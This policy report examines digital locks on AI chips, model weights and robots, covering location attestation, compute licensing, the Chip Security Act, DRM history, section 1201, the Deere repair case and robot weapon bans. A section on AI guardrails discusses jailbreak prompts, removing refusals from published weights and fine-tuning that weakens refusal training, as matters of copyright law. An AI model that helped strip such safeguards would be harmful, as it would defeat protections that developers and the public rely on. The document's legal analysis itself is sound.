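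The technique assumes that the owner of the hardware can't extract the processor's keys or read data as it travels between chips. Confidential computing mainly protects cloud customers from a host's software and administrators, and its makers mostly don't claim that it stops attackers who can take the machine apart. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that people with physical access could defeat several widely used versions of it, often with inexpensive equipment.

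A failed lock harms a model developer more than a robot maker. Defeating the lock on one robot usually unlocks only that robot, but someone who extracts a model's weights can publish them, which makes the encryption on every other copy pointless. Encrypting weights is therefore reasonable protection against a bank that values its contract, but poor protection against an intelligence agency with a hardware laboratory.

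### NVIDIA's limits on graphics cards

NVIDIA has tried both a firmware lock and a license term to control how people use its GeForce graphics cards, which it sells mainly to gamers. In early 2021 the cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded miners for repeating a particular calculation as fast as possible. To leave more cards for gamers, NVIDIA designed its new RTX 3060 to detect the calculation and run it at about half speed, a feature it later called Lite Hash Rate. It offered miners a separate line of products.

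NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale in February, the company released a test driver that left the limit out by mistake. It withdrew the driver, but people kept copies, and the cards already sold still accepted them. In May it began shipping revised cards that needed a newer driver, and it extended the limit to other models.

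By August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner could recover about 70% of full speed. Hackers who broke into NVIDIA in February 2022 demanded that it remove the limiter. That May the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards, about 14 months after the first of them went on sale. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

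The limiter therefore slowed miners for much of the period that mattered. It is less clear whether gamers benefited, because cards sold for well above their list prices through most of 2021 but might have cost even more without the limit. Every miner stood to earn more by defeating the lock, and one team could share its solution with all of them as a download.

In late 2017, NVIDIA changed the license for its GeForce driver, which the cards need to work properly, to forbid use in data centers. The new term exempted blockchain processing, which includes the mining that NVIDIA slowed down just over three years later. Data centers that obeyed would have to buy NVIDIA's much more expensive professional cards. The company said it did not intend to stop smaller-scale noncommercial research. As with Boston Dynamics' robots, buyers own the hardware but only license the software.

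No technical check enforces this term, so GeForce cards work as well in a data center as in a home. There is little evidence on whether customers comply. Rental services such as RunPod and Vast.ai have advertised GeForce cards by the hour, including the RTX 4090. That doesn't prove a breach, because some of the machines may be outside data centers and a host may have private permission. The largest cloud companies mostly rent out NVIDIA's data center products, but they have other reasons to choose them, including more memory and faster connections between chips. NVIDIA does not appear to have sued anyone over the term.

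NVIDIA can easily police the license term, at least against companies that advertise, though the term is easy to break. It can also withhold supplies or partner status from a host without going to court. The mining limit worked without anyone needing to find the miners, until someone shared a way around it.

### Checking where a chip is

Most proposals for locks on AI chips aim to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by routing chips through other countries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that computers containing NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China.

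Paper records and inspections can miss diverted hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the conspirators had already shipped servers to China, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

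A replica would fail an attestation check because it has no working chip to sign the report. Attestation alone doesn't show where a genuine chip is, but the time it takes to reply can set a limit. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed response. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × response time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away, so to fake a location in Singapore, its owner would have to extract the chip's private key and put it on a computer there. A slow network can also make the test inconclusive for an honest owner. If a chip in Singapore takes 17 milliseconds to answer, that time doesn't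 rule out Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and cheap because it can use attestation features that chips already have. It reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so they would combine it with inspections. A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected from the landmark servers, so somebody has to treat a missing response as a warning and investigate it.

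### Licenses for computing power

Location checks only show where a chip is, but offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept its license current. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who proposed time-limited licenses that a governing authority would renew. The chip would not need an internet connection, since someone could carry the new license to it as a signed code.

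A license could also limit how much computation a chip performs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power consumption, and added circuits could enforce a maximum. A chip averaging 400 trillion operations per second would use up a license for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. The review found no working prototype of on-chip metering designed for governance.

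Firmware could enforce a license sooner than new circuits could, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would face thousands of blocks instead of one component, but could still defeat them all by exploiting a flaw they share.

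Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The second processor could limit where a chip runs, how much computation goes into training a model, or which other chips may receive the finished weights.

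The rules could change over time. The second processor might require a signed firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner failed to install it. The rules could be controlled by the chip's owner or by a group of governments that would have to approve every change jointly. The designers want the system to be open source so that rival states can inspect it.

Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and reliable checks to take several years to develop. Early versions might depend on ordinary locks, seals and cameras. A companion engineering report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), also considers firmware changes and reusing a server's network card as the inspecting processor, which could reduce the need to wait for new chips.

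None of these proposals would do much about the chips already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that many can't be upgraded because they lack the necessary firmware. An evader could also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones to exceed a limit on computing power without the regulator noticing. Small groups will probably always find some unlocked chips, so Petrie and colleagues still see a need for ordinary intelligence work against terrorists.

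### NVIDIA, Congress and Beijing

NVIDIA has accepted location reporting but opposes switches that turn chips off. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The objection is serious for any design in which one stolen key could stop thousands of data centers. It also applies to expiring licenses, since whoever issues the renewals can shut a chip down by withholding one. FlexHEG's designers would reduce the danger by requiring several governments to approve a change, but that wouldn't protect against a flaw in the design.

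With NVIDIA's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, a data center operator installs a small program that collects data from its chips and sends it to NVIDIA. NVIDIA says each chip signs measurements of its firmware with a key stored on the device. A remote service compares the measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The program can't change anything on the customer's machine, so it can monitor the chips but not lock them. The firmware check, called attestation, works on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

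Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at launch, PC Guide reported. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then, it covered more than 100,000 data center chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but perhaps not from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

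The requirement gives honest hosts a strong reason to cooperate, because they need NVIDIA's next chips. But a smuggler who bought servers through a front company won't install the program, so NVIDIA would have to compare the chips it shipped with the chips that report, then ask about those that don't.

Congress may soon require some form of checking. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill would not require a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster had planned to go further. He told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license.

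In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this. The bill as drafted allows facility inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chip, so its effect would depend heavily on which the Commerce Department chose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that adding location checks would create new weaknesses in the chips. That risk seems smaller for a read-only program whose code anyone can inspect than for a new function inside the chip.

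As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last needed approval on December 3.

China objects both to the bills and to the idea of tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that the chip had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense package as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Such distrust gives foreign governments and companies a reason to buy chips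 from other suppliers, whose firmware the United States can't influence.

### What a chip can measure

Locks work best when a rule concerns something physical or something the maker has signed. The table applies this to several possible restrictions.

| Restriction | What a chip can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No use in a particular country | Rough location, from response times | Users who rent the chip from abroad |
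| No training above a compute limit | Operations performed | Work done on unregistered chips |
| Only approved software with safeguards | Signed measurements of the software | What people do with the answers |
| No surveillance without consent | Nothing reliable | Whether anyone consented |
| No military use | Nothing reliable | Who the user is and what the work is for |

The mining limiter could restrict a use because Ethereum mining was a single, distinctive calculation that looked the same whoever ran it. Surveillance has no distinctive calculation of its own. A company that analyzes video to count shoppers may run the same calculations as a police force that tracks protesters.

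Petrie and colleagues accept this limit, which also applies to safeguards trained into weights. A sealed chip could still ensure that a model runs only with an approved filter, but the filter would have no more information about the user's intentions.

Avellar and Grunewald turn to people and records for evidence about the purpose of a use. For example, an exporter can compare a customer's stated use with its known line of business, a method they rate as low in effectiveness. An auditor can also check how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer, which they rate as medium.

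## What copy protection and repair disputes show about digital locks

Film studios, game publishers and tractor makers began using digital locks to control products in customers' hands long before AI developers considered doing so. Their customers had strong reasons to break the locks, and many succeeded.

### How long the locks lasted

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. Each disc carried its own key in about 400 encrypted versions, one for each player key. A player unlocked the version meant for it and then decrypted the film. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that saved films from DVDs as unencrypted files. They had found a key in a software player that protected it poorly. Because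 CSS keys were short and the design had flaws, other programmers soon worked out many more. The studios could have omitted the version for one stolen player key from new discs, but omitting the versions for all of them would have made those discs unplayable on every honest customer's player.

Sony's PlayStation 3 held out for about four years after its launch in November 2006. The console ran only software that Sony had signed with its private key. Sony's signature method needs a new random number for every signature, but Sony used the same number each time. In simplified form, a signature *s* on a file with fingerprint *h* is

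*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*,

where *d* is the private key, *k* is the random number and *r* is a public value that depends only on *k*. Two files signed with the same *k* give two equations with two unknowns, so anyone can solve them:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *d* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *h*₁) ÷ *r*.

A group called fail0verflow presented this flaw in December 2010, and people could then sign software as if they were Sony. The group argued that the console had gone unbroken for so long partly because Sony let owners install Linux on it until April 2010, which left skilled hobbyists little reason to attack it. The timing fits, though one console is weak evidence. If the group was right, a robot maker that lets owners run their own programs may face fewer capable attackers.

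Many publishers add Denuvo to PC games to check that each copy is licensed. Some versions were cracked within days, while others lasted years. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* describes a study by William Volckmann of 86 Denuvo games sold on Steam between 2014 and 2022. A crack in the first week cost the publisher about 20% of the game's revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, delaying the crack from the first week until after the sixth would save the publisher about $7.5 million.

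Volckmann had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts, so the percentages are approximate. Heise's *Games* reports that crackers did not break the protection on expensive or well-reviewed games any sooner than on others, so game quality is less likely to explain the difference. After twelve weeks, a crack made practically no difference to revenue. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo, which many players dislike, without losing much revenue.

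A lock that fails after three months can therefore fully serve a game publisher's purpose. It would do much less for a developer that forbids use in weapons, because an armed robot is as dangerous in the fourth month as in the first. Delay still has some safety value if, for example, a model is good at finding software flaws, because a few months may let defenders fix many of them before attackers can use the model freely.

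### One break or many

Once someone has decrypted a film, the result is an ordinary file that others can play on any computer without defeating the lock themselves, so the studio has to stop everyone who tries to break it. If 5,000 people attack a lock independently and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

A lock tied to an online service can last longer because the seller never hands over the whole product. Owners of modified PlayStations could run pirated games, but Sony could ban the consoles from its online network. Someone who copies World of Warcraft gets the program that runs on a player's computer but not Blizzard's server software, which runs the game's world. Enthusiasts have built imitation servers, but these need maintenance, and Blizzard can find and sue the people who run them.

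However, the server has to do work that the product needs to function. In 2013, Electronic Arts released a version of its city-building game SimCity that required a constant internet connection, and said the game relied on its servers for important calculations. Within days, a player showed that it would run offline with a small change to the code. A robot that only contacts its maker for permission to start has the same weakness. A robot whose planning runs on the maker's servers is much harder to unlock, but it also stops working properly wherever the connection is poor.

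### Section 1201

Congress passed section 1201 of the Copyright Act in 1998 to give copyright owners more legal protection in what the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) calls the emerging digital environment. It forbids three things:

- breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work;
- making or supplying tools designed mainly to break such locks;
- making or supplying tools designed mainly to break locks that prevent copying or other infringement.

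Eight film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* under the ban on tools for posting DeCSS on its website. They won in 2000, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling the next year. The program had already spread too widely for the studios to eliminate it, and people who wanted to copy films could still find free software. But the law kept DVD copying out of mainstream products. In 2009, for instance, a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer.

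Like copyright, section 1201 binds people who never agreed to a contract. Suppose the second owner of a robot decrypts its firmware and deletes a rule against unapproved accessories. The maker could ask for an injunction and statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. It could also sue a company that sold an unlocking tool, and that company would be easy to find because it has to advertise.

Courts disagree about whether breaking an access lock violates section 1201 when the person infringes no copyright. The Ninth Circuit held that it can, in a case about a World of Warcraft bot. The Federal Circuit had required some connection to infringement in a 2004 dispute over garage door openers. Under the Federal Circuit's rule, an owner who unlocks a robot only to use it differently might not be liable. Neither rule covers an owner who attaches a gun to the robot without altering its software.

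#### The exemptions

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on breaking access locks, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2018), these exemptions apply only to the act of breaking a lock and leave the bans on lock-breaking tools in place. A farmer may therefore be allowed to unlock a tractor but unable to find anyone who can safely sell the software to do it.

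The Office has extended the repair exemptions gradually. It added medical devices in 2021. In 2024 supporters asked for an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, but the Register recommended one only for food-preparation machines in shops and restaurants, because she found too little evidence about other equipment. An existing exemption for consumer devices would probably cover a household robot, but the owner of an industrial robot such as Spot would find it harder to identify an exemption that applied.

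In the round now under way, the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she intended to recommend renewing every exemption but the one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the device maker Philips and the trade group AdvaMed had objected to that exemption, which a court had upheld eight weeks earlier. The exemption has not ended, but its supporters must now make their case again, as they would for a new one. The Office has grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes, one of which covers repair. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027 and replies on March 22. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

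#### AI guardrails

In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior. The Register of Copyrights recommended against it, mainly because she thought the researchers didn't need it. Her reasoning in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) covers three kinds of guardrails: filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and training that teaches a model to refuse.

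Under section 1201, a lock "effectively controls access" to a work if getting in normally requires supplying information, or applying a process, with the owner's authority. A password meets this definition, but a guardrail does not, because users need no key to get an answer and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass. The Register also doubted that a jailbreak prompt, meaning one worded to get around a model's refusals, breaks a lock, since the system processes it like any other prompt. She added that someone who opens a new account after a ban is using valid credentials, and most trial courts don't treat that as breaking a lock.

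The Register was skeptical about fine-tuning too. Refusal training is unlikely to count as an effective lock, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

The Register's analysis covered only hosted systems, and courts don't have to follow it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office, disagreed on one point, arguing that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would be breaking a lock. But the Register's reasoning seems even stronger for published weights, because anyone who downloads the file can read and change all of it without a key. A developer is therefore unlikely to succeed in using section 1201 against someone who removes Llama's refusals. The developer would have a stronger claim if the weights were encrypted, because encryption is plainly a lock and the package would normally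 include human-written software that copyright protects.

### John Deere's repair software

A modern John Deere tractor contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run its engine and other systems. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), the government said repairers needed Deere's Service ADVISOR software to diagnose, calibrate and reprogram these units. Deere gave the full version only to its authorized dealers. The version it offered farmers could not reprogram a control unit, so a farmer who installed a new one could still have to wait for a dealer to make the tractor accept it, and a delay of a few days during harvest can cost more than the part.

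Deere told the Copyright Office in 2015 that buyers received only an implied license to operate the software in their vehicles. The Librarian of Congress nevertheless approved an exemption that year for owners repairing vehicles, including tractors. The exemption allowed owners to bypass the digital locks but did not provide the software they needed to do so. In 2017 Vice reported that American farmers were using cracked copies of Deere's tools, many from Eastern Europe, that they had found on invitation-only forums. In 2022 a hacker known as Sick Codes took full control of a Deere display unit and ran the game Doom on it. That method involved soldering onto the circuit board, while a farmer with cracked dealer software needed only a laptop and a cable.

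The Federal Trade Commission sued Deere in January 2025, accusing it of monopolizing repairs, and five states eventually joined the case. Deere replied that it could not monopolize repairs because its dealers, which are separate businesses, did them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025, reasoning that Deere controlled who could compete because it decided who could use the repair tool. He also thought that farmers who knew about the restriction when they bought a tractor might not have foreseen what it would cost them over the machine's life. A robot maker could face the same argument even if it discloses its locks in the sales contract.

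Deere settled on July 8, 2026, without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent shops the same repair functions its dealers have for ten years, on fair and reasonable terms. These include reprogramming control units and, when a repair requires it, disabling "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function". By the end of 2026, Deere must also let people reprogram equipment offline. The FTC says the terms cover pairing new electronic parts with a machine and restarting one that has shut down because of an emissions fault. The order needed Judge Johnston's signature to take effect, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime.

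Farmers had brought their own case in 2022. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the class may have more than 200,000 members, so the average payment would be below $495 before legal fees. One of the original lead plaintiffs objects that the compensation is too low. The court will hold its final hearing on January 19, 2027.

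Deere kept some control. It may check users' credentials before giving them access to the details of a particular machine, and it keeps its rights in the software. The order defines repair by the machine's factory specifications, so a farmer can demand the means to make a tractor work as Deere designed it, but the order doesn't clearly entitle anyone to make it do something else.

### Newag's trains

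In 2022, several trains in Lower Silesia, Poland, would not start after SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced them. SPS had won the maintenance contract over competitors including Newag, the trains' manufacturer. SPS could find no mechanical fault, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to examine the software.

The team reported in December 2023 that the code contained the map coordinates of several workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. A train that stayed at one of them for at least ten days would no longer move. Other trains had software that reacted to a replaced part or produced a false fault after a certain date. The team also found that pressing a particular sequence of buttons in the driver's cab could unlock some trains, and that trains belonging to other Polish operators contained such code.

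Newag denied installing the locks and suggested that someone else had tampered with the software. It sued SPS and the researchers, claiming among other things that they had infringed its copyright. European law gives people in their position some protection. In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors that affect how it works. The contract can set conditions on such corrections but cannot forbid them altogether.

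A robot maker could use the same technique to keep its machines away from a battlefield, since code can check for a war zone as easily as for a rival's workshop. The owner cannot tell from outside which places the code checks for. In Poland, skilled researchers worked for months to find out, and they were then sued for it.

### Laws that open the locks

A lock that prevents misuse also blocks legitimate work. A robot that rejects every unsigned component will reject a secondhand knee motor as well as a homemade trigger. Encrypting the firmware hides the weapons rule from people who want to delete it, but also hides security flaws that researchers would report. A license that ends when the robot is resold may stop a dangerous buyer, but it also makes the robot worth less to legitimate buyers.

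Parts pairing is the practice lawmakers have restricted most directly. A manufacturer links a part's serial number to one device, which then disables features or shows warnings if it detects a different part. In 2024, Oregon passed the first US ban on using parts pairing to block repairs, and Colorado and Washington followed. These laws mainly cover consumer electronics. Oregon's exempts video game consoles and medical devices, among other products, so makers of some heavily locked devices can still use parts pairing to block repairs there. Colorado passed a separate repair law for farm equipment in 2023.

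The EU's repair directive of 2024 has applied since July 31, 2026. It requires manufacturers to repair listed products, which include phones, tablets and washing machines but not industrial robots, even after the legal guarantee has expired. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they can justify it by "legitimate and objective factors", which include protecting intellectual property. A manufacturer could use that exception to defend a safety lock, but it would have to explain why the lock needs to block repairs.

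These laws weaken any lock that works by excluding everyone except the maker, because they require that more people receive tools that can change the device. None of them creates a right to misuse a product. In the United States, the pressure has come from both parties. A Democratic majority at the FTC started the Deere case, and a Republican majority settled it. The Republican chairman had voted against suing, but Ferguson (2026) explains that he objected because the suit interrupted settlement talks, not because he opposed helping farmers.

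### What the safety evidence supports

Manufacturers say that open access to their devices would endanger people, and the best evidence for this comes from diesel trucks. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, often with software that reprogrammed the engine. The extra nitrogen oxide pollution was equivalent to adding about nine million trucks to the roads. Many ordinary owners will disable a safeguard if doing so adds engine power or saves money and somebody sells a convenient tool.

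Locks also seem to deter theft. After Apple introduced a lock in 2013 that makes a stolen iPhone useless without its owner's password, officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York within a year, though other causes may have contributed. Many legitimately discarded phones have also been shredded because their owners forgot to turn the lock off.

The evidence for keeping independent repairers out is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the servicing of medical devices in 2018 and found too little evidence to conclude that it posed a widespread danger to public health. It considered independent servicers important to the health system. In a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions in general. Injuries from bad repairs may go unreported, but a manufacturer should have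 more evidence than that possibility to justify excluding its competitors.

Security arguments against open repair access are strongest when a tool works remotely. In 2023 the US road safety regulator warned that a Massachusetts law requiring open access to car data could let an attacker send commands to many vehicles at once, including steering and braking commands. It later accepted a version of open access in which a mechanic connects from close by. The same distinction would suit robots, because a stolen password for a remote service could affect a whole fleet, while a mechanic who must stand next to a machine can damage only one at a time.

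Keeping researchers out can leave dangerous flaws in place. In September 2025, two security researchers published details of a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared the same built-in encryption key, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take one over, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others nearby. Owners might never have learned of the flaw if nobody had examined the firmware.

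### Robots and weights

If developing a way to unlock a robot costs *F* and applying it costs *c* per machine, then unlocking *n* machines costs

*F* + *n* × *c*.

Suppose a team spends $50,000 finding a way to replace a robot's security chip, and each replacement takes $2,000 of skilled work. Unlocking ten robots would cost $70,000, or $7,000 each, and every additional robot would still cost $2,000. If the team instead finds a software flaw and publishes a program that exploits it, the cost of unlocking each additional robot, *c*, falls almost to zero. Sick Codes' soldering was the first kind of method, while the cracked Deere tools and the Unitree flaw were closer to the second.

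| Product | What later users need after the first break | What the seller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Film on DVD | A copy of the file | Sue people who sell copying tools |
| Game console | The method, applied to each console | Patch the flaw and ban consoles from its network |
| Online game | An imitation server that someone maintains | Change the game and sue server operators |
| Tractor or robot | The method, and sometimes physical work on each machine | Patch connected machines, withhold service and sue tool sellers |
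| Encrypted weights | A copy of the extracted file | Encrypt the next version better |

Robot makers can expect more from their locks than film studios could. They can limit the damage from a single break by giving each machine its own keys and making the lock hard to defeat without opening the case. They can also, as the Deere order suggests, give owners and independent mechanics full repair functions through identified accounts, and protect the weapons rule with a separate, narrow lock. Hobbyists with working repair tools would then have less reason to look for cracked ones. An army that captures or buys 200 robots may still be willing to pay $2,000 per robot to break the locks.

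Encrypted weights are much more like a film, since one extracted copy can serve everyone. They are also a more attractive target than most films, because a leading model can cost far more to train than a film costs to make. Delaying extraction can still benefit a developer that expects to replace the model within a year, because its paying customers will want the new version by then. But someone who wants the old model for surveillance can still use it once it is extracted.

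## Switching off robots, drones and terminals from a distance

Besides relying on built-in locks, a maker that stays connected to a machine can tighten the rules with an update, decline to renew a license or order the machine to stop. Robot makers differ widely in how much of this power they claim in their contracts.

### What robot makers' terms allow

Boston Dynamics and its Chinese competitor Unitree both restrict military or weapon use of their four-legged robots. The table compares Boston Dynamics' terms of sale for Spot with the conditions Unitree publishes for its robot dogs.

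| | Boston Dynamics | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Weapons, and intentional harm or intimidation of people or animals | Terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and some military purposes |
| Stated consequence | Loss of the warranty and the software license | Unitree accepts no responsibility for losses |
| Remote disabling | The company may disable some or all functions | No clause |
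| Resale | The software license does not transfer, and discounted university robots have extra limits | No clause |
| Changing the terms | Both sides must agree in writing | Unitree may do so without notice |

Unitree's military ban covers only purposes that "jeopardize national security and interests", and it doesn't specify which nation's, so a Chinese army unit could argue that arming a robot dog serves national security. Mounting a rifle would probably break Unitree's separate rule against unauthorized modification, but the main penalty in its *Terms & Policies* is loss of the warranty. Unitree also warns buyers under sanctions that they may be unable to register a robot or use its functions, which suggests it has some control over robots through accounts.

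Boston Dynamics claims the power to disable a robot for reasons unrelated to weapons, including unstructured use in the home and any non-academic work by a university that bought its Spot at a discount. A court might readily accept the shutdown of an armed robot but hesitate to accept one that protects a pricing policy.

The company also requires American police and other public safety buyers to adopt a policy on how they will use Spot, publish it before the first delivery and enroll in a training course. The policy should address surveillance and weapons, so residents can compare what the police do with what they promised.

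An owner can sell a Spot but may not transfer its software, so the next owner presumably needs a new license from Boston Dynamics. That gives the company a chance to vet a buyer it did not choose. It has more control over a rented robot, which remains its "sole and exclusive property" under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023).

### The 2022 pledge and what followed

On October 6, 2022, six robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so (Fortune, 2022). Their letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, lists Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The companies also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk of weaponization. Brendan Schulman, who led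 policy at Boston Dynamics, suggested these features might include remote identification, payload detection or remote disabling, according to The American Genius.

The pledge contains no means of monitoring or penalizing the signatories. It also exempts existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. In *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, Boston Dynamics says it still welcomes police and military customers for work such as inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs.

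Unitree had trouble tracing its robots even before it signed. In August 2022, a robot that closely resembled its Go1 model appeared with a rocket launcher at a defense fair in Moscow. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, the company said it sold only to civilians and could not trace the robot's source, and it blamed resellers.

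Some customers were easier to check. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, examined Chinese procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight universities that bought Unitree products held licenses for classified defense work. One of them, North University of China, stated in December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology", two months after Unitree promised to review its customers' plans. It is unclear whether Unitree saw the statement, but Kharon found it without special access to the robots.

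Armed Unitree robots have since appeared in several countries' military tests and exercises. Kharon reports that US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in 2023. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video of a robot dog with a visible Unitree Go2 logo firing a rifle. That July, a college in Chongqing showed two Unitree robots in a military training exercise, where one carried a rifle and the other launched a rocket across an athletic field. Unitree responded in August that it was a civilian company and that third parties had made all such modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*.

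Unitree's explanation is plausible, since a buyer can attach a weapon without the maker's help, but this also means the pledge can achieve little once a robot has been sold through a university or a reseller. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W appeared in a joint exercise in Mongolia in 2026. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) also describes Chinese state television showing an armed Unitree robot with troops on an exercise.

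Exercises and propaganda films are weak evidence of use in combat. Analysts told Kharon in 2025 that robot dogs probably had limited battlefield value for the time being. Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies and other records for Reuters in September 2026 and found no evidence of an armed humanoid robot in an operational unit. Some of the most alarming footage is fake. DW traced a widely shared video of a Unitree "robot squad" to a user who had labeled it AI-generated entertainment.

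A military customer that accepts Boston Dynamics' ban can also buy an armed robot from another manufacturer. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign the pledge. In October 2021 it had exhibited one of its robots with a rifle built by another company.

### How a maker keeps control after the sale

A maker can tie a robot to a user account and suspend the account. Under Unitree's (2023) privacy policy, owners pair their robots through a phone app, and anyone who cancels an account can no longer use the company's products and services. The policy describes cancellation at the owner's request, so it doesn't prove that Unitree can stop a robot against the owner's wishes. Unitree also promises that control commands and operation logs stay on the phone and the robot. If so, the company would seldom have evidence of misuse to justify a suspension.

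A maker can use updates to add rules to a machine it has already sold. The owner can refuse an update unless the machine needs a current version to start.

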